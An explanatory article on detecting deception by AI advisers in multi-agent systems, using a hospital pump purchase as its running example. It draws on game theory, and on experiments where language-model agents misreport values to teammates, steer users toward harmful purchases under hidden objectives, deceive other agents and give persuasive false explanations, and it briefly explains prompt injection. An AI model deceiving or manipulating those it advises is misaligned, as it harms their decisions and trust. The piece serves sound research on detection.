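# Detecting deception by AI advisers in multi-agent systems

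## What is the benevolence assumption, and what counts as deception by an adviser?

Deception detection in multi-agent systems is the study of how to tell when an agent that supplies information or advice is intentionally misleading those who rely on it. An agent is a program or person that acts and communicates in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose contributions are combined into one result, such as a purchase or a diagnosis. The designers of many such systems have assumed that all the agents share goals and help one another, which is called the benevolence assumption. Under this assumption, a wrong answer is a fault to repair, but if the assumption is false, an agent may have given the wrong answer on purpose, and checks that catch faults may miss it.

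Suppose a hospital buyer must choose an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. Three manufacturers have made offers. The buyer asks five AI advisers the same questions: how often each pump fails, what it will cost over ten years, how soon it can arrive, and which one to buy. The hospital's finance office runs the first adviser, its engineers the second, its nursing staff the third, and a purchasing cooperative of several hospitals the fourth. The fifth belongs to one of the three manufacturers, which offers it free to customers.

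An adviser is an agent whose recommendation or information another party uses to decide. The buyer is the decision maker, who receives the advice and bears the consequences. An agent's principal is the party it acts for, and the fifth adviser's principal is the supplier. The hospital could also set up a monitor, a separate program that reads everything the advisers write and flags what looks deceptive, though a person could do the same job.

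Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, distinguish the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the counterparty, whom the agent talks to and whose interests may conflict with the principal's. They argue that "help whoever you are talking to" is the wrong objective for such an agent. For example, an agent selling a used car for its owner should not tell a caller the lowest price the owner would take. The hospital buyer is the fifth adviser's counterparty, so the adviser could meet Li and Shi's standard of loyalty perfectly and still not be on the buyer's side, without malfunctioning in any way. This kind of loyalty requires keeping secrets, but keeping a secret is not in itself deception.

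### Where the assumption came from

The benevolence assumption goes back to distributed artificial intelligence, a field that took shape around 1980 and divided problems among several programs. Durfee (1992) surveyed its methods in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*. In task sharing, an agent with a job it cannot do announces the job to the network, collects bids and picks a bidder. Designers generally assumed that any agent with the ability and the time would accept it. In result sharing, each agent sees only part of the problem, such as one portion of a country's air traffic, and passes its partial findings to the others, without requiring anything in return, until a complete solution emerges. As Durfee describes them, neither method includes a step for checking whether a finding is honest.

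*Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) named this premise the "benevolent agent assumption" and rejected it for the real world. Rosenschein and Genesereth wrote that virtually all their colleagues had assumed that agents' goals were identical or at least didn't conflict. They argued that real agents have their own goals and won't necessarily help each other with information or actions. These goals may conflict only partly, as with army vehicles from two allied countries, or an automated secretary that has to represent its owner when arranging a meeting. Rosenschein and Genesereth replaced benevolence with bargaining, in which each agent states which joint outcomes it would accept, and an outcome that all of them accept becomes a binding deal. Agents in this model can disagree, but they keep their word. Their messages are offers, so the model doesn't yet cover an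 adviser that gives a false failure rate.

Durfee reports that some researchers defended the benevolence assumption by arguing that these agents are artificial, so whoever builds them can give them a common goal. That seems right as long as one party builds all of them, but the hospital did not build the fifth adviser. Durfee also points out that agents with a common goal can still disagree. Specialists in marketing, design and manufacture may all want a good, profitable car, but each interprets that goal through different knowledge and preferences. Likewise, if the finance adviser and the nursing adviser recommend different pumps, that alone is not a sign of bad faith.

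Mohamed and Huhns's *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* traces two senses of "benevolent" in the literature. For Rosenschein and Genesereth, benevolent agents have common or non-conflicting goals. For others, including Jennings, Wooldridge, d'Inverno and Luck, a benevolent agent accepts every request for help. (Durfee and colleagues objected in 1987 that agents of the first sort are really selfish, since each serves only its own interpretation of the shared goal.) In the buyer's case, an adviser can be benevolent in one sense but not the other. The fifth adviser answers every question at any hour, so it is benevolent in the second sense, but not in the first, because its goal is to sell the supplier's pump. The cooperative's adviser may want exactly what the buyer wants and still fail the second test by refusing to reveal what another hospital paid. Shared goals matter for deception,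 and a buyer who treats readiness to answer as evidence of them is making a mistake.

Santos and Li (2010), in *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*, wrote that the benevolence assumption behind advisory systems, in which people or programs advise a decision maker, is "rarely valid in the real world". They noted that people detect deception at a rate only slightly above chance and hardly improve with training. Santos and Li proposed looking for deception in the correlations between advisers instead of in faces and gestures. The assumption has persisted nonetheless. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, observe that earlier multi-agent systems in machine learning also assumed that agents' objectives were aligned.

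### Deception and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, so a person can deceive by packing a suitcase, wearing a borrowed uniform or staying silent. It does require success, so if nobody ends up with a false belief, there was at most an attempt to deceive.

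Suppose the supplier's records show that 4% of its pumps fail each year. Each of the following cases leaves the buyer with wrong or puzzling information, but only the first two are deception.

| What happens | What it is |
|---|---|
| The fifth adviser has the records and tells the buyer that one pump in a hundred fails. The buyer believes it. | Deception by lying |
| The fifth adviser says, truly, that the supplier has recalled no pumps this year. It leaves out last December's recall so that the buyer will think the pump has a clean history, and the buyer does. | Misdirection: deception by true but selected or slanted statements |
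| The engineers' adviser finds the one-in-a-hundred figure on a public website and repeats it in good faith. | Misinformation: false information without intent to deceive |
| The finance adviser leaves a year of servicing out of its ten-year total. | Error |
| The nursing adviser recommends one pump in March and another in April, after a trial on two wards. | Honest change of opinion |

Lying and deceiving overlap, but either can happen without the other. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie that the buyer sees through is still a lie, though it deceives no one. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his interrogators to look in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. The traditional definition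 also rules out lying to something one takes to be a mere robot, whereas anything that can have beliefs can be deceived. This difference matters once the buyer lets a purchasing program make the choice. False figures sent to that program might not count as lies, but they could still deceive it if a program can have beliefs.

Misdirection is harder for a monitor to detect, because checking each sentence against the records finds nothing wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She had a date with the former boyfriend the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks. Omission alone is not enough for misdirection, since no adviser can recite a pump's entire service history and every useful answer leaves something out. The second case in the table is deceptive because of the adviser's purpose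 in choosing what to include.

Some philosophers hold that one can deceive inadvertently or by mistake. I think purpose still matters for detection, though it may make little difference to a hospital with a ward full of bad pumps. A deceptive supplier's falsehoods will tend to favour the supplier, whereas honest errors can favour either side, and correcting one falsehood does not remove the motive for the next. In an account by Dartmouth Engineering, Santos similarly calls intent to mislead a much larger threat than unintentional mistakes.

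Li and Santos (2012), in *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process*, proposed a way to distinguish deception from honest changes of opinion, new ideas and misinformation by examining an adviser's arguments. On their account, a deceiver starts from the conclusion and adjusts the arguments to fit it, so the arguments conflict both with what this speaker would normally believe and with what an honest person would believe on the way to the same conclusion. An honest change of opinion shows only the first conflict, and a new idea shows only the second. Misinformation can show both, but its distortions are scattered, whereas a deceiver's spread from argument to argument towards the conclusion. Li and Santos tested the idea on a simulated story from a television court drama, so it remains a hypothesis about real advisers.

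### Belief and intention without a theory of machine minds

All these distinctions depend on what an adviser believes and intends. People disagree about whether a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) has beliefs or intentions. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) avoid this dispute in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* by defining belief and intention in terms of behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of who decides what, what each agent can observe beforehand, and how decisions and chance lead to payoffs. One can change the diagram to let an agent observe a fact it could not see before, then work out what the agent would have done.

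An agent believes a claim, on their definition, if it acts as though it knew the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it known the claim to be false. It intends an effect if that effect was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided otherwise had the effect already come about. A sender deceives a target about a claim when three conditions hold:

1. the sender intends to bring about the target's decision;
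2. the target believes the claim, and the claim is false;
3. the sender does not believe the claim.

The third condition is slightly weaker than its counterpart in the traditional definition, which requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. It therefore also covers an adviser that says a pump is safe without having a view on whether it is.

Ward and colleagues analyse a war game in which an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. The army gains 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent gains 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. Suppose the opponent attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army then earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. A strong army also defends, so the opponent learns nothing from seeing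 the army defend and does best not to attack, since the army is probably strong.

When the army is weak, all three conditions hold. The opponent acts as though the army were strong and would have attacked if it had known the army was weak, so it has a false belief. The army defends in order to prevent the attack, and could have retreated if the opponent had been certain not to attack anyway. Because the army defends whether it is strong or weak, its behaviour does not show that it believes it is strong.

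The fifth adviser could be doing the same. Suppose it recommends the supplier's pump whatever the records show, but would have described the records plainly if the contract had already been signed. Suppose also that the buyer would have declined the pump after seeing the records. The adviser then deceives the buyer whenever the pump is bad and the buyer trusts the recommendation. A printed brochure with the same words would not meet the definition's first condition, because it would read the same after the signing as before. The definition also excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire's sincere wrong call, and messages garbled by noise.

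None of this requires a view about consciousness or inner thoughts. It also suggests a test: run the program again with one fact changed and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a human salesman. The supplier could do this easily because it controls the fifth adviser, but the buyer mostly could not.

An earlier paper by Ward and colleagues, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), defines an incentive to deceive without explicitly mentioning belief or intention. It includes cases where a program misleads a person as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. This sets a higher standard of truthfulness than the 2023 definition, which requires intention and so excludes unintended side effects. The higher standard may suit safety-critical uses.

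Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions, and that treating belief as all or nothing ignores the difference between a buyer who is certain about a pump and one who only leans towards it. The LessWrong post *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* adds that we ascribe belief and intent to an agent as a whole, while the states inside a model are steps of an algorithm. A simple correspondence between the two may exist for some beliefs and intentions but not for others. An investigator could therefore use a behavioural definition to label answers as deceptive and still not know where in the model to look for the deception.

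In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) propose a rival definition that ignores intention and measures the listener's loss. A speaker is deceptive if the listener ends up worse off than if the two had never talked, where "worse off" can refer to the outcome, the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or both. They asked 50 people to rate the deceptiveness of conversations in three scenarios, including a house sale, and compared the ratings with their measures. For the house sale, the ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the loss in outcome, 0.67 with the loss in accuracy and 0.70 with a combination fitted by regression. For a nutritionist's advice, even the combination reached only 0.37. In all three scenarios, the ratings followed false beliefs more closely than bad outcomes, which supports keeping belief at the centre of the definition. Another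 problem for the buyer is that the rival definition would count an honest adviser as deceptive if it repeated a wrong figure and so cost the hospital money.

### How to score a detector

Whatever definition of deception the hospital adopts, it needs two figures to judge its monitor. The detection rate is the share of deceptive cases that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. A monitor that flags every message has a detection rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100%.

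Many monitors produce a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest advisers. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. Even with a high AUROC, the hospital still needs another way to choose its threshold.

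The base rate is the share of all cases that are deceptive. It is a property of the advisers rather than the monitor, but it strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. When deception is rare, even a good monitor may raise most of its alarms over honest advice.

Measuring any of these rates requires already knowing which cases were deceptive. Li and Santos used simulation partly because this is often unknown in real cases. The fifth adviser's one-in-a-hundred figure is easy to label once the supplier's records are open. Its failure to mention last December's recall is much harder to label, because the label depends on why the adviser left it out.

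## Why do AI advisers fail to be benevolent?

An adviser may leave last December's recall out of its answer for any of four reasons. It may work for someone other than the buyer, its training may have rewarded something other than the buyer's interest, someone may have tampered with it or its sources, or other agents may have swayed it. The first is the obvious worry about the supplier's adviser, but the other three can also affect the advisers that the hospital runs itself.

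### The adviser works for someone else

The fifth adviser belongs to a seller. An advertiser who pays for recommendations would bias the advice in a different way, and so would a rival hospital that wants the same scarce pumps. In each case, the adviser knows something the buyer needs to know, and its principal wants a slightly different choice from the one the buyer would want. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) worked out how much such an adviser can credibly convey. Its model became the standard account of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified.

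Suppose the buyer must decide how many pumps to order. Let the hospital's true need be a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest order it could want. Before hearing any advice, the buyer thinks every value is equally likely. The adviser has studied the wards and knows the need exactly. The buyer wants to order exactly what the hospital needs, while the adviser wants an order larger by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual order and the one it wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. Both sides know this setup, including b.

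If the adviser's bias b is 0.1 and the buyer believes every report, the adviser reports a need of 0.3 as 0.4 and gets the order it wants. A buyer who knows about the bias will subtract 0.1 from each report, so the adviser will add 0.2 instead, and so on. As a result, no exact report can stay credible. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for an MIT course, gives the general condition that full honesty is stable only if the adviser never prefers the decision that would follow from different facts.

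The adviser can still have reason to tell the truth if its messages are vaguer. Suppose it says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The buyer's best response is to order the middle of the range, which is 0.15 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. If the need is 0.2, the adviser would like an order of 0.3. Telling the truth leads to an order of 0.15, which is 0.15 too little for the adviser, while lying leads to an order of 0.65, which is 0.35 too much. The adviser therefore tells the truth, because it wants to exaggerate slightly and can only exaggerate a lot.

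The figure of 0.3 comes from the case in which the adviser doesn't care which message it sends. If the dividing point is x, the two messages lead to orders of x/2 and (1 + x)/2. An adviser who sees a need of exactly x wants x + b, and it is indifferent when that amount lies halfway between the two orders:

x + b = 1/4 + x/2, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the dividing point x is 0.3. If it were anywhere else, an adviser who saw a need close to it would sometimes prefer to send the false message, so the buyer could no longer take the messages literally.

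With b = 0.25, the formula gives a dividing point of 0, so a "below" message would never apply. If the dividing point were 0.2, the buyer would order 0.1 or 0.6, and the adviser would prefer the larger order whenever it wanted more than 0.35, which is whenever the need exceeded 0.1. The adviser would therefore say "above 0.2" whenever the need was above 0.1. Repeating the calculation with a dividing point of 0.1 lowers it to 0.05, and further repetitions keep lowering it until "above" covers every possible need and gives the buyer no information. The buyer does best to ignore the adviser and order 0.5.

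Wolitzky's equation for the dividing points also gives the results for smaller biases:

| Bias b | The most the adviser can credibly convey | Buyer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | Two ranges, divided at 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | Three ranges, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | Seven ranges | 0.003 |
| 0 | The exact need | 0 |

The ranges get wider towards the top of the scale. An adviser biased towards larger orders can be fairly precise about a small need, since reporting one goes against its interest, but it has to stay vague about a large need.

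The adviser also loses from this. Its average loss is the buyer's plus b squared, or 0.041 when b is 0.1. If it could commit to reporting the exact need, its loss would be 0.01. An honest or even mildly greedy supplier therefore has a reason to want its adviser's figures to be checkable.

Nobody in this model is deceived, because the buyer knows the adviser's bias and accounts for it when interpreting each message. A buyer is deceived when it takes a biased adviser for a neutral one. With b = 0.1, this trusting buyer almost always orders 0.1 too much (an order can't exceed 1), and its average loss is just under 0.01. That is less than a third of the wary buyer's loss of 0.031, because the trusting buyer gets detailed information. The comparison reverses when the bias is large. At b = 0.5, the trusting buyer loses 0.167 on average, twice as much as a buyer who ignores the adviser. Whether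 suspicion benefits the buyer therefore depends on how far the adviser's interests are from the buyer's.

The supplier and the hospital agree that a hospital with greater needs should order more, but they may have no such common ground on whether to buy the supplier's pump at all. Wolitzky notes that an adviser's answer to a yes-or-no question conveys nothing if the adviser wants the same answer whatever the facts are. Changing the question can help. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and the buyer will purchase at most one. The seller says only which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. The hospital could likewise listen to the fifth adviser on which of the supplier's pumps suits its wards, and disregard its opinion of the other manufacturers. Wolitzky questions how robust this honesty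 is, because it depends on the seller not caring which good it sells. A slightly higher profit on one pump could be enough to undermine it.

### Rules that take away the gain from lying

The hospital can't choose the supplier's interests, but it has some say in the rules for dealing with the supplier's agents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, looked for rules under which an agent gains nothing by lying. (Rosenschein had earlier co-written the paper that named the benevolence assumption.) In one of their examples, two postmen who each want to walk as little as possible can exchange letters at the post office before setting out. They declare which letters they have, then agree on who will deliver what.

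A postman can lie by hiding a letter or by inventing one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call an invented letter a phantom if he couldn't produce it when asked, and a decoy if he could write it on the spot.

Suppose both postmen have letters for the same two addresses, and the road network has no loops. They agree to take one address each and toss a coin for the easier one. The easier trip saves a postman 4 units of walking and the harder one saves 2, so each can expect to save 3. Now suppose one of them falsely claims to have another letter, for a distant house beyond the easier address. The other postman wouldn't gain by going that far, so the liar gets the easier address, which is supposedly on his way, and saves 4. He never goes to the distant house, and the other postman can't tell.

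A different rule removes this temptation. Instead of dividing the letters, the postmen draw lots, with suitable odds, and the loser delivers everything. A postman who invents a letter may then have to hand it over, which he can't do. A postman who hides a letter must still deliver it himself, even when the other has drawn the round. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that under this all-or-nothing rule a postman can't gain by hiding letters, inventing them or both, provided that an extra errand never adds more work to a list of errands than it would to a shorter list contained in it. They call such settings concave. Examples include postal rounds on a network without loops and queries to a shared database.

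On a network with loops, the rule can fail. In one example, the first postman's own round has length 6, the second's has length 4, and a single trip covering all the letters has length 7. If both are honest, they save 3 in total, an average of 1.5 each. The first postman then invents a decoy letter to an address that adds nothing to his own round but raises the apparent length of the joint trip to 9. This slightly improves his odds in the lottery that decides who makes the trip. If he is chosen, he skips the decoy and walks 7, whereas the second postman would walk 9. The liar's average saving rises from 1.5 to 1.72, and the honest postman's falls from 1.5 to 0.5. To know that such a lie is safe, the liar only needs to know that his own round is longer than the other postman's.

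These proofs apply to two agents with enforceable agreements, and the fifth adviser has no agreement with the hospital. But a buyer can still apply the principle. If the contract promises a refund whenever more than one pump in a hundred fails, a supplier that invented a low failure rate will have to pay refunds, much as the postman is penalized for inventing a letter. The refund would not address the missing recall unless the contract also required the supplier to disclose recalls.

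### What language models do with private knowledge

Unlike the postmen and the cheap-talk adviser, language models don't calculate perfectly, so it takes experiments to find out whether they exploit private knowledge. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) with a simulated search by two drones. In each round, a coordinator chose four map squares and sent them to the first drone, which knew what every square was worth: −1 for a hazard, otherwise 0, 1 or 2. The first drone passed the squares and their values on to the second drone, which had no other source of information. The second drone picked a square, then the first picked from those that remained. Both had orders to maximise the team's score and, subject to that, their own.

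Over eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone reported 128 values, and 72 of them (56.25%) were false. It misreported values in every run, at rates from 37.5% to 75%. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In one round, it swapped the values of a square worth 2 and a square worth 1, and reported the other two values correctly. The second drone chose the square falsely reported as worth 2, and the first drone took the square that was actually worth 2.

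The team would have scored 3 points in that round either way, and the lie only changed who got the larger share. The drone's orders ranked the team's score above its own but didn't mention honesty, so a lie that moved points from one teammate to the other didn't violate them. The drone told larger lies in the last round of the same run. It reported a square worth 2 as a hazard and then took that square itself. It also described a real hazard as worth 1, and a teammate that believed this could have flown into it.

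The second drone behaved like the trusting buyer. In the run that Huang and colleagues set out in full, it chose the square with the highest reported value in all four rounds. It is less clear how many of the 72 false reports came from the incentive, because language models also make copying errors. Comparing the reporting drone with one that had no score of its own would separate the two causes. Still, the pattern of exchanged values looks more like strategy than carelessness.

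Private knowledge can also hurt a buyer even when no one says anything false. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had a supplier and a purchaser haggle for up to ten rounds. The supplier knew its production cost, the purchaser knew the most it would pay, and any price between the two would leave both better off. The supplier's share of that gap was largest when it could see the purchaser's limit, reaching 56% in one set of prices and 68% in another. Knowing more did not always help, since in one setting the two almost never agreed when the supplier knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative. These figures are rough, with three runs per condition, but they suggest that the hospital should be careful about what it asks the fifth adviser. If it asked "what can we get for this budget by March?", it would reveal both its budget and its deadline to the supplier.

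### Training rewarded something else

The finance office, the engineers and the nurses have no pumps to sell, but their advisers may still fail to serve the buyer, because no one can train a language model directly on a hospital's interest. Training needs a signal that people can collect in large quantities, such as existing text to imitate or ratings of answers. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), lists three ways training can encourage deception.

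One cause is imitation, since a model that learns from human writing also learns from sales brochures and cover-ups. Another is a misspecified reward, which measures something close to what the designers wanted but not the same. Suppose users rate each answer as soon as they have read it. An adviser that confidently backs the pump the buyer already favours may get a better rating than one that lists its doubts, and no rating will reflect failures that appear two years later. Chen and colleagues mention studies in which leading models showed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

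The remaining way is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, an adviser might learn to get its recommendations accepted. As long as users accept only good recommendations, nobody will notice the difference. The difference would become visible when the adviser met a user too busy to check. Chen and colleagues likewise say that gaps in supervision, unfamiliar conditions and outside pressure can trigger deception in a model already disposed to it.

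Their survey defines deception without reference to intention. A message is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that does not match the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender stands to gain. This definition can cover an unplanned habit that training reinforced because it was rewarded. Ward and colleagues' definition, by contrast, would cover the overconfident adviser only if it chose its words to win the buyer's agreement.

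Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces nonsense or departs from its source material, by the gain that deception brings. The distinction is less clear when raters reward confident answers, because a confident invention then brings a gain too. The survey also claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when conditions trigger them. This is hard to test without an independent measure of "enough", because if a system stays honest, one can always say its incentive was too weak.

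A fault of this kind affects every copy of a model. If the finance, engineering and nursing advisers all run on the same model, all three may lean towards whatever the buyer seems to prefer, and the buyer could mistake their agreement for three independent judgements.

### Someone has tampered with the adviser or its sources

An adviser with a loyal operator and sound training may still give advice that serves an outsider. Somebody with access to the engineers' adviser could change its standing instructions. An outsider without access could try prompt injection, which means planting text where the adviser will read it, such as a sentence hidden on a web page. The planted text can work as a command because language models receive both their instructions and the documents they consult as text, and don't reliably keep the two apart. An outsider could also falsify the facts the adviser looks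 up.

Under the previous section's definitions, the two kinds of tampering have different results. If the engineers' adviser finds a false failure rate on a doctored website and repeats it, it is passing on misinformation. The deceiver is whoever doctored the website, and a monitor that looks for insincerity in the adviser may find none, because the adviser acts as though the figure were true. Similarly, if anyone had asked the second drone in Huang and colleagues' search where the best square was, it would probably have given a wrong answer in good faith. To catch this sort of deception, the hospital has to trace the figure to its source.

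If the outsider has instead given the adviser new orders, the adviser itself may deceive. It is then in much the same position as the supplier's adviser, except that the buyer doesn't know it. The buyer discounts what the fifth adviser says about the supplier's pump but trusts the engineers' adviser. In the cheap-talk model, the largest losses occur in this case, when a trusting buyer faces a bias of unknown size.

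The meaning of a message can also drift gradually as one agent after another restates it, even if none of them intends to deceive. Huang and colleagues include this drift among the risks they list. After a few summaries, "No recalls this year" can become "no recalls", leaving the buyer with the same false belief that the supplier's adviser might have tried to create.

### Other agents have swayed the adviser

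When advisers can read one another's answers, a single deceptive adviser may be able to mislead the buyer by swaying the others. Huang and colleagues found that groups of agents drifted towards the majority's opinion over repeated rounds of discussion, even when the moderator had begun with the opposite view. In one experiment, agents summarised news in which a popular but false story competed with less visible information that experts had verified. Similarly, when one agent was marked as having higher status, the agents after it dropped plans that met the written standards and adopted that agent's position.

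Huang and colleagues stress that the agents in these discussions were not selfish. They gave too much weight to how many agents held a view and to those agents' rank, and too little to evidence. So if the hospital lets its five advisers confer, the fifth could state its one-in-a-hundred figure early and very confidently, and the rest might adopt it. The buyer would then hear the same figure from all five advisers, though only one meant to mislead.

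Agents can also set out to influence each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways one agent might get another to approve a flawed request. It found that deception worked best, raising approval by 35.5 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for persuasion and 15.0 for coercion. Unlike the baseline runs, these runs continued after a first refusal.

### Were the models told to deceive?

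The main objection to much of this research is that the experimenters asked for the behaviour they found. Lying on request shows that a model can lie, and perhaps that it follows instructions well, but not that it would lie without being asked. Smith and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on persuasion between agents, which used scripted roles to tell the models what to do. It also applies to their own study, since they told each agent which means of influence to use.

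The experiments in this section differ in what the models had been told:

| Experiment | Instructions | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues: approval of flawed requests | Get approval by a named means, such as deception | Ability to deceive |
| Huang and colleagues: two drones | Maximise the team's score, then your own; by their account, no instruction to misreport | Readiness to deceive when a private goal rewards it |
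| Huang and colleagues: haggling | Get the best price and close the deal | Use of private knowledge, with or without false statements |
| Huang and colleagues: group discussion | Play a role in a joint decision | Susceptibility to majorities and authority |

Only the drone experiment comes close to showing deception that nobody requested, and even there the experimenters supplied the motive by telling the model to maximise its own score. There is some merit to the objection that this amounts to telling it to do whatever raises that score. But an employer who offers a sales bonus has not ordered the staff to lie, and it is useful to know which of them will. The results from Huang and colleagues' drones and Smith and colleagues' agents cannot show how often an adviser would deceive if its only goal were to help the person asking.

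Smith and colleagues' study also suggests that instructions may not fully determine how agents behave. The researchers tried to keep agents that were only supposed to persuade from making false claims, but agents sometimes ignored such limits, so the researchers used other language models to check the transcripts for false statements. They also had to check for agents that refused to exert any influence.

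How much the objection matters depends on the cause of the deception. The supplier writes the fifth adviser's instructions, and an intruder who takes over the engineers' adviser can rewrite its instructions. Either could tell an adviser to deceive, so the hospital needs evidence of how well an adviser can deceive when instructed to. Nobody has told the nursing adviser to mislead the buyer, so the danger is that it learned to do so in training. Experiments with instructed models provide very little evidence about that. They also can't provide a base rate, because the experimenters choose the share of deceptive cases.

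## What do deceptive advisers do to human decisions, and do people notice?

Experiments that instruct models to deceive can show what deceptive advice does to people, because the researchers know which option the adviser is pushing and which one is best. The experiments need a comparison group, since people also change their minds after honest conversations. They can't provide a base rate for deception.

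### Advisers with a hidden target

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial of this kind with 233 people. Each participant considered three imaginary problems, which were either purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or personal troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every problem came with a description of the user's needs and four options, one suitable and three harmful. One of the harmful purchases was cheap but looked like a scam, with few or no reviews and only a pre-order page. Another exceeded the budget to provide features the user hadn't asked for. The third had a low initial price but required a subscription that eventually broke the budget.

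Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an AI for at least ten turns and rated them again. The AI was always OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, but its instructions varied. The neutral adviser was told to serve the participant's interest. One manipulative adviser had a secret target, one of the harmful options. It was told it would earn 100 points if the participant came to favour the target, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the suitable one. Another had the same target and points, plus a list of tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

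| Change after the conversation | Neutral adviser | Hidden target | Hidden target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the suitable option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal troubles: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal troubles: switched to the suitable option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

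For purchases, the hidden target raised the rate of harmful switches from 28.3% to 61.4%. The paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% and 62.3%, which would narrow the gap from 33.1 points to 26.5. People who consulted the manipulative advisers also missed most of the improvement that people got from a neutral one. A buyer who started with the wrong pump would lose the chance of correction, even if the manipulative adviser never changed the buyer's mind.

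Harmful switches were common with the neutral adviser too. Sabour and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has biases of its own, and some people may have reconsidered and chosen badly. So if the hospital finds that its buyer switched to a worse pump after talking to the fifth adviser, that alone is weak evidence of deception.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates, so GPT-4o didn't need it to manipulate users. Sabour and colleagues go further and conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, even in agents that nobody explicitly designed to manipulate. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the adviser without the list was still told to influence the user covertly and to think about the user's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before each reply. Testing the effect of a hidden objective by itself would require giving the model a favourite product and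 saying nothing about concealment or weaknesses.

In conversations about purchases, the adviser with the list made up information in only 3.9% of its replies. It far more often tried to make the user feel good (29.8%) or to divert attention (23.1%). Most of its influence therefore probably came from tactics closer to misdirection than to lying, and fact-checking would mostly miss these tactics.

The participants had less information than a hospital buyer would, because the products had no brand names and the AI was the only party to consult. They also spent no real money. These conditions probably made them easier to influence. The adviser also knew each participant's scores on a personality test, an advantage a supplier might not have.

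### False explanations

A deceptive adviser will usually give reasons for its advice. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reasons make a false claim more convincing. The researchers asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", and the others also saw an explanation. The researchers made roughly half the verdicts deliberately wrong and revealed this only at the end.

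Wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines and doubt about true ones more when they came with explanations. These deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers didn't reliably protect people, and neither did having little trust in AI. But participants found an explanation less credible when it didn't logically support the verdict.

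One of the examples suggests why a false explanation might beat a true one. A false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive explanation described a national bus tour, named its campaign and listed Raleigh among the stops. An honest adviser can often report only that something didn't happen or wasn't found, while a deceptive one can add any amount of detail. A buyer faces the same imbalance when comparing "we found no evidence that this pump is safer" with a page about the supplier's testing programme.

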